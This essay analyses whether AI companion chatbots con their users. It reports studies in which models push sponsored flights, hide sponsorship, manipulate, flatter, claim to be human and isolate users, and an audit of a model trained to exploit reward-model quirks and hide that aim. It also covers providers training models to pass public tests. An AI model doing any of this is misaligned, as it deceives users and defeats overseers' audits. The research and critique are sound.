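Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot can deceive people. It can mislead them about the outside world, as a medical robot would if it exaggerated a patient's illness to sell treatment. It can suggest that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, which he calls superficial state deception. It can also conceal a capacity or inner state that it has, which he calls hidden state deception. His example is a robot that politely looks away from someone while recording them with a concealed camera.

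Danaher thinks behaviour is the best evidence of feeling, so he doesn't regard a robot's show of affection as deceptive just because it comes from a robot. He worries much more about hidden states. He argues that people who share their lives with a companion form what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a thick relation, like friendship or family, which brings duties of loyalty, so a companion that secretly works against its user betrays her. Danaher adds that makers who sell robots as friends shouldn't escape these duties by saying the product is only a robot.

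A confidence trickster typically combines both kinds of deception. He pretends to be fond of a widow, which is a false show of feeling, to hide his plan for her savings. Simulated warmth alone involves at most the false show of feeling. A companion that says "I missed you" may be claiming a feeling it doesn't have, but its warmth becomes part of a confidence trick when it helps conceal a purpose the user would object to, such as selling her a particular mattress. That purpose may be the provider's, and the model needn't represent it.

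Danaher argues that if every relationship with a robot is fake, his critics will find it hard to explain what is especially bad about a robot's betrayal. But Madoff's friendship with his clients was fake too, and he still betrayed them, because he had invited their trust. A provider that invites trust by selling a robot as a friend can betray its customers in the same way, even if Turkle is right that the robot's feelings are an illusion.

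The provider also has to know enough about what is happening. Voinea and colleagues point out that Goethe couldn't change *The Sorrows of Young Werther* once readers had it, even after people linked it to suicides among young men. AI companies can monitor conversations and update their systems, so they can often foresee harm and do something about it. Voinea and colleagues argue that this makes the companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm, even though they can't control every reply.

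This standard tests for carelessness, and a company can fail it without conning anyone. But suppose its staff learn that some users believe the companion loves them, and that these users spend the most. If the staff keep the declarations of love for that reason, the company is conning those users.

### Users who know it is a machine

The most common reply to the charge, that nobody is fooled because users know they are talking to software, is less reassuring in light of the history of the first chatbot. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Gleick explains that it looked for keywords and rearranged the user's own words. When someone typed that he was terribly depressed, it asked whether that was why he had come, and when he mentioned his wife, it asked to hear more about his family.

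Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked, but she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He later wrote that even brief contact with such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The story is weaker evidence of delusion than Weizenbaum thought. The secretary may just not have wanted her boss to read what she typed, as most people want privacy while writing in a diary. A more recent example is harder to explain this way. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who knows the philosophical literature on consciousness, wrote in May 2026 about his long conversations with Anthropic's Claude. He said while talking to such systems "I totally forget that they are machines", and that he didn't tell his chatbot when he doubted its consciousness, for fear of hurting its feelings.

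Voinea and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, based on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. Someone watching a horror film can fear the snakes while knowing that none are in the room. Children playing doctors can use a cup as a stethoscope without believing it is one. Walton calls the cup a prop, an object that guides a game of make-believe. The philosopher Fintan Mallory applies this to chatbots, treating the text they generate as the prop. On this view, users can be moved by a chatbot without believing anything false about it.

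This fits what some users say. Ayrin said of Leo, "I don't actually believe he's real", but she said his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. If they are right about themselves, the fourth premise is false of them, at least as far as love is concerned, and they are no more conned than readers who cry over a death in a novel.

But Voinea and colleagues think chatbots are a "leaky" kind of fiction. A novel has chapters and an end, while a companion is always available, remembers what you told it last week, and appears in the same sort of window as messages from real friends. It can also talk about your actual life. Ayrin can pretend that Leo loves her, but if she followed his advice about work, she might lose her real job.

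Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares technological illusions to stage magic. The comparison is useful because a magician's audience has agreed to be fooled, but only about certain things. If the magician makes a watch vanish, its owner expects to get it back. Likewise, a user who has agreed to pretend that an AI companion loves her hasn't agreed to let it steer her purchases.

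In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton thinks that users can suffer a different kind of harm even if they benefit from a chatbot and know it doesn't care about them. They can still experience the relationship as one of mutual care. Such a person is trying to use her capacity for friendship on something that can't be a friend. Helton compares her to someone who sincerely seeks knowledge through pseudoscience. The attempt is bound to fail, and Helton thinks this is bad in itself, though the benefits may outweigh it.

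One reader objected that if you ask a friend to tie your legs together, the friend hasn't wronged you by stopping you from walking. I think this is a good objection for someone who knowingly uses a chatbot to feel less lonely. In any case, the harm Helton describes wouldn't make the relationship a confidence trick, since it would occur even if nobody profited.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

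Some users don't know what they are talking to. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports that Turkle has interviewed parents whose children were convinced there was a person inside the computer or phone. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses a robot used with autistic children. It argues that superficial state deception may be worse for children than Danaher's view suggests, because long contact may teach them that they have a relationship the robot can't really have.

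Adults who are unsure can ask, but they won't always get a true answer. On 2 and 7 November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, gives these results:

| Service | What the chatbot said about being human |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, a time traveller | Yes |
| Character.AI, "Oscar Wilde" | Yes, and fond of champagne |
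| Nastia, one chatbot | Not quite |
| Nastia, another chatbot | Yes, "fully flesh and blood" |
| Nomi | It definitely thought so, but later said it couldn't tell |
| Kindroid | Mostly, having been born human |
| Pi | No, it was an AI |

These are single conversations, so they don't show how often each service gives false answers. Some of the answers are also more misleading than others. Nobody is likely to believe Oscar Wilde is typing to them, and the time travellers were apparently playing a part. The second Nastia chatbot is more worrying, because it said it was answering "straight-up" and gave no obvious sign of role-play.

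Staying in character does not excuse a chatbot from answering a sincere question truthfully. An actor may shout "Fire!" as part of a play, but if someone in the audience asks whether the theatre is really burning, he should stop acting. Users who ask "Are you human?" are often sincere too, and a chatbot that answers in character makes it harder for them to find out that they are taking part in a fiction.

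### What the law makes providers disclose

Several governments now require providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, according to Plural Policy's summary. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. The rules are stricter for users the provider knows are minors. The provider must tell them that they are talking to AI and, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

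The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a companion's operator to tell every user that she isn't communicating with a human, whether or not she would otherwise be misled. The operator must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, not only companions. It requires providers to design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant.

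The three-hour reminders will reach fewer people than one might expect. A fifteen-year-old in California who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never see one. In New York she would see only the opening notice each evening.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, hopes the reminders will also weaken attachment. He told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people who know they are talking to AI still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can stop them from developing feelings for it. This may help people who get carried away, as Dawkins did. It seems less likely to help someone like Ayrin, who was attached to Leo while fully aware that he was an AI. In the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, labeling a friend's apology as AI-assisted did change how people saw it, but they hadn't known about the AI's help until then.

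There is little direct evidence on whether reminders work. Babel and colleagues cite an argument that false beliefs about chatbots can lead people to apply the wrong social rules even when they know what they are talking to, but that isn't a test of reminders. It is also unclear how strong the attachments are. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* that a review of 12 studies found people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. To test reminders, researchers would have to give them to some regular users and not others, then compare the two groups after several weeks.

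### Knowing whose interests it serves

Even if everyone read and believed a notice that a chatbot is software, their other questions would remain unanswered. Madoff's clients knew he was human but not what he was doing with their money. A chatbot user can likewise know that she is talking to software without knowing whether a company paid for its recommendation, whether its training rewarded long conversations, or who will read what she tells it.

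The first version of SB 243 went further. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, or from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Before passing the law, the legislature dropped this rule, which would have limited what providers could use their chatbots for, but kept the notice that tells users what the chatbot is.

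As a stronger remedy, Schneier proposes treating some AI providers like doctors and lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Danaher mentions the same idea. A duty like this would help even users who never read notices, because it would apply whether or not they understood the provider's business. Someone would still have to check that the provider was keeping it.

### When the comparison works

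The comparison with a confidence trick is closest when a provider knowingly profits from a false belief that its chatbot's warmth helps to maintain. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a widower that it is a real woman who loves him, and the company allows this because men who believe it buy more gifts. The company is then using the chatbot to carry out a confidence trick. The same would be true if he knew the chatbot was software, but the company had secretly arranged for it to recommend a bad investment that earned the company a commission. He would then be mistaken about the chatbot's purpose rather than its nature, and the mistake would cost him just as much.

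The comparison to a confidence trick only partly fits a chatbot that has learned to flatter people without anyone planning it. The chatbot may mislead a user badly, and she may renew her subscription as a result. But until the people in charge know about the flattery and keep it for the money, she is more like someone with a bad adviser than a dishonest one. Many companion apps probably fall in between. Their users know they are paying for software, and the staff may care about their wellbeing, but users can't see how much the company's wish to keep them subscribing has shaped what the companion says.

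ELIZA wasn't a confidence trick, even if Weizenbaum was right that it caused delusions, because he wasn't using them to get anything from his secretary. The hospital app isn't one either, because its gentle voice reminds a patient of things that are good for him. And if someone like Ayrin pays a known price for a love story, and it has no hidden purpose, nobody has conned her, though she might still spend more time on it than is good for her.

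## What would reveal the difference

Someone who wonders whether her chatbot is on her side can look for evidence in what the system does when her good conflicts with something else, what happens inside the model, and what the provider rewards and promises. She can observe some of the system's behavior herself, but she depends on researchers for evidence about the model's internals and on the provider for most of the rest.

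### Three polite goodbyes

A user can learn more from how an AI acts when its aims conflict with her interests than from its kind tone, which reveals very little. The simplest example is whether it lets her leave when it has a reason to keep her talking.

Suppose caring systems let a user leave without pressure 95% of the time, while systems trained to keep people talking do so 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but real companion apps also differ, and one of the six in the farewell audit never pressed anyone to stay. If a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind, and it simply wishes her good night when she leaves, the probability that it is caring rises to about 70% (odds of 95 to 40). Three independent exits like this multiply the odds by 95/40 three times, which raises the probability to about 93%.

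If a system protests when a user tries to leave, that is stronger evidence about whether it cares than if it lets her go gracefully. If caring systems protested 5% of the time and systems that only simulate care protested 60% of the time, a single "please don't go" would lower her confidence that the system cares from 50% to about 8%.

The 93% figure is right only if each exit is an independent test. A provider that has read about the farewell experiments can train its system to say goodbye nicely without changing anything else. Suppose half of the engagement-driven systems have been trained this way and now let people leave as often as the caring ones do.

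| Good exits in a row | Chance that the system cares, if no provider has trained for the test | Chance that it cares, if half the engagement-driven systems have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 65% |
| 10 | over 99% | 67% |

With the coached systems included, even a thousand polite goodbyes couldn't raise her confidence that a system cares above two thirds, because coached systems behave exactly like caring ones on this test. She would learn more from a different kind of conflict, preferably one that nobody had prepared the system for.

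### A flight at twice the price

A system that recommends a rival's product may directly cost its provider money. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines, but did not order them to. Each user could take a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one for little more than half the price.

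Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Well-off users can more easily afford the loss, but they still get nothing for the extra money.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission to estimate how much weight a model gave to each side. It is the same idea as estimating how much a shopkeeper would give up to spare his customers harm. In simplified form, their equation is

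log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (gain to the user) + γ × (gain to the company)

where α is the model's general tendency to recommend that flight, and the gain to the user is negative because she pays more. Most models took some account of what the user could afford, but the size of the commission made a less consistent difference. They behaved less like salesmen chasing a bonus than like clerks who had been told what to push. Some of them recommended the sponsored flight so often, though, that a bigger commission could hardly have raised the rate.

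Telling a model to serve only the customer usually helped. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often responded to this instruction by recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, so judging a chatbot by its well-intentioned instructions can mislead.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in the models' replies, but when the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been fairly restrained in the first experiment, failed to disclose it 98% of the time. A test for lies alone would have passed every model, and a user who had seen Claude recommend the cheaper flight might have expected it to be more open about sponsorship than it was.

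*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for a related bias, favouring their own maker's products. For example, a Meta model might put Meta's Llama first when asked to rank chatbots. The 14 models tested, all old by now, showed this bias in 29% of the relevant tests, with rates ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first made this request, the rate fell to 1.0%. With two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

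The table puts the two prices side by side, so she has less need to trust the system, though it doesn't show that the system cares about her. This works for flights, where she knows what she wants and can compare the options herself. A comparison helps less when someone is asking the wrong question. In another of these experiments, a user described being in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. That user probably needed something other than a comparison of payday lenders.

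### Unwelcome advice

Bluntness by itself is a poor test, because rude strangers say unwelcome things, as honest friends sometimes do. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a system says the right thing to the particular person it is talking to. They tested 28 systems in conversations with 500 invented people. A model trained on real users' messages played each person for 20 turns, and revealed more private matters only when the system being tested had earned it.

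One of these people is getting married next year and is terrified. She already dreads hearing that she is overthinking it. In an illustration of the test, she closes up when a reply calls her "sweetheart", tells her the fear is normal and predicts that the couple will be very happy. A plainer reply observes that marriage may look to her like giving up her say in her own life, and she begins to explain.

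Liu and colleagues found that the most common failure was offering warmth in place of real support. The AI systems they tested were better at recognising feelings than at helping people manage them or challenging people tactfully. Three models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom. AI models did all the scoring, and the study had no human counsellors for comparison, so the ranking may partly reflect what AI judges tend to score highly.

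A person's willingness to confide in a system is also an unreliable sign that the system deserves it, because a good swindler is skilled at getting people to confide in him. He listens carefully and doesn't rush to cheer anyone up, so he might do well on this part of the test. CompanionBench can expose clumsy warmth, but a patient swindler would be harder to catch until he had something to gain.

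### Sending people elsewhere

A provider that profits from conversation has some reason not to send users to their friends. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models on 368 messages written to resemble those people send to AI companions, using themes from Reddit posts. All four models encouraged users to bond with them more often than they set limits on the bond, and the limits were weaker when users seemed more vulnerable.

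Inability doesn't explain this very well. When users said that the AI was growing or learning, all four models explained their limitations. When users spoke of love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four to point them toward other people. But it was among the least likely to set limits when users described their distress. Someone who had tested it with a declaration of love could easily have misjudged how it would treat her in a crisis.

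Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *EUDAIMONIA*. They took 322 opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT and adapted another 647 from similar ones. For each message they checked whether a model flattered the user, presented itself as a replacement for human company, tried to prolong the conversation, or broke one of six other rules. The 26 models presented themselves as a replacement for human company in 63% of the checks for that behavior. Huang and colleagues had chosen messages that older models handled badly, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

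The best models have improved quickly. Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the worst result, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the best result at 13.8%. But the rules also forbid a model to express emotions, so a curt system could score well without helping people much.

### Practising for the exam

Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026, four months after Huang and colleagues published the 969 messages, so its developer could have trained it on them. To check for this, Huang and colleagues had held back 229 longer conversations. All the models did worse on these, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which also came out in September, still had the two lowest rates.

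That makes it unlikely that the two models had only learned the answers to the public questions. But a developer could still have trained a model to follow the rules in that kind of chat, because the rules were public and the hidden conversations came from the same collection as the public ones.

Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to train undesirable behaviour out of models. Users may well benefit, since a chatbot that has learned not to isolate people is better than one that hasn't. But once a developer has trained a model on a test, a good result mainly shows that the training worked, and is little evidence of what the model would do in a conflict that the test left out.

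A mimic can also pass a test because the tested model isn't quite the product people use. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) gave 13 models hidden objectives in 1,000 scenarios and had each talk to a simulated user for four turns. An AI judge scored 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

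No model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. The models relied on flattery and subtler kinds of misdirection, which would be harder for a user to notice. Yue and colleagues also found that changing DeepSeek V3.2's hidden instructions strongly affected how it manipulated people. So a model that behaves well under a researcher's instructions may behave differently under a companion app's.

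Even a test run in good faith can clear a system by mistake. Maier and colleagues' first attempt to reproduce the flight experiment found sponsored recommendations in just 4.7% of trials, though the original results had led them to expect about 65%. They had set their AI judge's word limit too low, so it ran out of words while reasoning and never gave a verdict, and their program recorded each answer as unclear. They noticed the error because they had an earlier result to compare with. A provider testing its own product might have welcomed the 4.7% figure and not looked further.

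### Looking inside

A system's conduct does not always show why it acts as it does, and researchers have begun to look inside models for the reasons. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. In CogManip, the models wrote out their reasoning before each reply, and the judge used it to help identify hidden aims. But the model generates this reasoning as text, just as it generates the reply, and the reasoning may omit whatever actually changed the answer.

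A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. To find out how it represents sycophancy, researchers can record its activations while it flatters people, record them again while it is frank, and subtract one average from the other. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this with two open models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). When they pushed the activations in the direction of this difference, the models became more sycophantic. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the activations and then saw the behaviour change.

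Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had internal patterns for concepts such as fear, calm and love, and these patterns influenced its behaviour. Strengthening some of the positive patterns made it more sycophantic. The paper doesn't conclude that the model feels anything, but the result should worry anyone who hopes to establish a chatbot's goodwill by finding something like love inside it, since strengthening that pattern could make its advice worse.

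Representing care doesn't entail being motivated by it. Iago understands Othello's love for Desdemona very well and uses that knowledge to destroy them both. A model that can write a convincing love letter for a character in a story must represent love somehow, but that doesn't mean it cares about the person who asked for it.

A representation of the user's good would count as a motive only if it affected what the system does for the user, even when the user's good and approval conflict. Suppose a man asks a model about a changing mole on his back, hoping to hear that it is nothing. Researchers would need to find one pattern in the model that tracks whether he will be well and another that tracks whether he will be pleased, then weaken each in turn. If the model stopped sending him to a doctor when they weakened the first pattern, but still sent him when they weakened the second, that would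 be good evidence that his health, not his approval, explained the advice. They would have to repeat the test with other people and other problems before calling the first pattern anything like goodwill.

Researchers have had more success in finding hidden aims than in finding good ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of exploiting quirks in the reward models that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit some of the quirks in training and then exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

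Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using a mix of internal analysis, probing questions and searches through the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed.

This is encouraging about what auditors can do, but rather discouraging for users, who are in the fourth team's position. The case was also easier than many real ones, because the teams had good reason to suspect there was something to find and somebody had deliberately given the model a definite aim. A habit of flattery that nobody intended might be spread more thinly through the model.

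Anyone with the skill and the computers can study a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Researchers need the provider's permission to do this with most popular chatbots. Even then, a dishonest provider could easily pass an audit by having separate software choose which mattress to advertise and insert its name into the hidden instructions. The motive would be the company's and the model needn't share it, so auditors could study the model for a year and find nothing wrong.

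### What the company pays for

The provider's records could show things that neither conduct nor activations can, such as what training rewarded. For example, they could show whether the company scored medical answers by doctors' judgements or by patients' thumbs-up.

Another clue is what the company pays its staff for. If the managers of a companion app get a bonus when the average conversation grows longer, they'll probably find ways to lengthen conversations, even if they like their users a great deal. A bonus for subscriptions that last a year is better, but it still gives nobody a reason to help a user who no longer needs the app.

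The most convincing measure would count some departures as successes. A provider could ask departing users whether they were leaving because their lives had improved, and pay its staff more when the answer was yes. This would cost the provider money, so a company interested only in revenue would be reluctant to copy it. Such a company would prefer to keep its old measure under a nicer name, such as "satisfaction", so users would need to know how the company calculated it.

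Publishing these measures would also let people apply Baier's test of whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on.

Przepiorka and Diekmann explain why honest providers may not volunteer such information, even though doing so could set them apart from the others. In their model, a trustworthy person has a reason to go to the trouble of proving his trustworthiness when people would otherwise refuse to deal with him, but not when they already trust him enough to go ahead. A provider whose users already confide in its chatbot therefore has little to gain by opening its records to them.

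Some providers do publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to be sycophantic, to respect users' ties to other people, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself.

Users and reporters can hold a company to documents like these. But the documents are easy to write, and even a sincere company can fail to follow its own. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Such guidelines are more useful when outsiders can compare them with what the company trains and sells.

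By late 2026, some outsiders could look more closely at AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

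Access of this kind could help users if it covered the questions that matter to them. An evaluator who looks only for dangerous capabilities might never ask how the company pays the people in charge of a chatbot's personality. A provider with something to hide would also benefit from giving evaluators broad access to its models but limited access to its financial records.

### Promises a court can enforce

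The law could require more than disclosure. Bruce Schneier has proposed treating some AI providers like doctors and lawyers. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue for a duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). This duty would forbid companies to use people's data, or design products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. For example, a companion app that learned a user was sleeping badly couldn't use this to sell her an overpriced mattress.

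In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that similar duties would work for social media companies, because directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may want what harms users. A doctor can usually earn a living by treating patients well, but a company that sells its users' attention may have to change its whole business before it can be loyal to them. The same would be true of a companion app that depended on advertising, though less so of one that charged a fee for a limited course of support.

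Narrower rules, such as the ban on undisclosed advertising that Figueroa proposes, would be easier to enforce. An investigator could check whether a mattress company had paid for a recommendation and whether the user was told. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a year of friendly conversation was in the user's best interests.

Suppose a broad duty worked, and a provider stopped exploiting lonely users to avoid the fines. Its users would have good grounds for relying on it, just as Baier's shoppers could rely on security guards to keep poison off the shelves. But its compliance wouldn't show them that anyone at the company cared about them. If the legislature repealed the duty, a company that had complied only to avoid fines would have no reason to continue.

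An enforceable duty is still worth having. Most people don't need their bank to care about them, and a user who knows that a court will hear her complaint can ask for advice without first settling what the company feels. If the company breached the duty, she could say that it had wronged her as well as disappointed her. The duty may also attract better providers, because a company that already intends to treat people well gives up little by accepting it, while one that plans to exploit them gives up its profits. Accepting the duty would therefore be some evidence of good intentions, or at least of a plan to make money honestly, but only if providers were free to refuse it.

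### How much checking deters faking

Inspection costs money, and nobody can inspect everything. The model of mimicry by the political scientist James Fearon in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* helps to show how much is enough. An inspector has to decide whether checking someone who seems genuine is worth the trouble. It is worthwhile only if the share of mimics among those who seem genuine is more than

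*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*))

where *d* is the cost of a check, *l* is the loss from missing a mimic, and *p* is the chance that a mimic gets through a check.

A user might be able to test her chatbot in an hour that she values at £20, and might lose £50 by trusting a mimic. If her test catches half of the mimics, the threshold is 20 / (50 × 0.5), or 80%, so testing is worthwhile only if at least four in five systems that seem caring are mimics. A regulator might spend £200,000 on an equally accurate inspection, but it would count the losses of all users together. If these came to £5 million, its threshold would be 8%.

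In Fearon's model, when inspectors check some cases but not all, the share of mimics settles at this threshold. If there are more mimics, inspectors check more often and some mimics give up, while if there are fewer, inspectors check less often. Leaving each user to check for herself could therefore allow far more fakery than a public inspector would, even if the users were perfectly sensible.

A second formula shows how likely inspection must be before faking stops paying. If a warm manner costs a provider almost nothing, the chance of an inspection has to be at least

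*v* / ((1 − *p*) × (*v* + *c*))

where *v* is what a mimic gains by passing and *c* is what it loses if caught. Say a provider would make £10 million by passing, and inspections again catch half of the mimics.

| Penalty if caught | Chance of inspection needed to deter faking |
|---|---|
| £90 million | 20% |
| £30 million | 50% |
| £10 million | 100% |
| Nothing | No amount is enough |

If getting caught carries no penalty, a provider will fake even when it expects an inspection every time, because it escapes detection half the time and is otherwise no worse off than if it hadn't tried. The same applies to benchmarks that anyone can fail without consequence, except to the extent that bad publicity drives customers away.

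Successful inspection also tends to undermine itself. Once it has deterred most of the mimics, inspectors find almost nothing, and further checks look like a waste of money. If they then check less, the mimics come back. Fearon's solution is for a government to commit in advance to checking everyone, as it does with airline passengers. The equivalent for chatbots would be a law requiring every companion app to pass an inspection before release and after each major update, even if the last few inspections had found nothing wrong.

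One optimistic assumption in the model is that inspectors never mistake a genuine case for a mimic. But in the goodbye example, caring systems made a fuss 5% of the time, so a regulator that imposed a £90 million fine for one clingy farewell would sometimes punish the wrong company. Heavy penalties therefore need more evidence than a single bad reply.

The model also assumes that inspectors know how good they are. Fearon thinks they may well overrate themselves, since they have no record of the mimics they miss. An inspector who thinks she catches 90% of mimics when she catches 50% will inspect too little, and mimics will take advantage. Audits like the one by Marks and colleagues can correct this overconfidence, because the people who planted the secret aim know which teams missed it.
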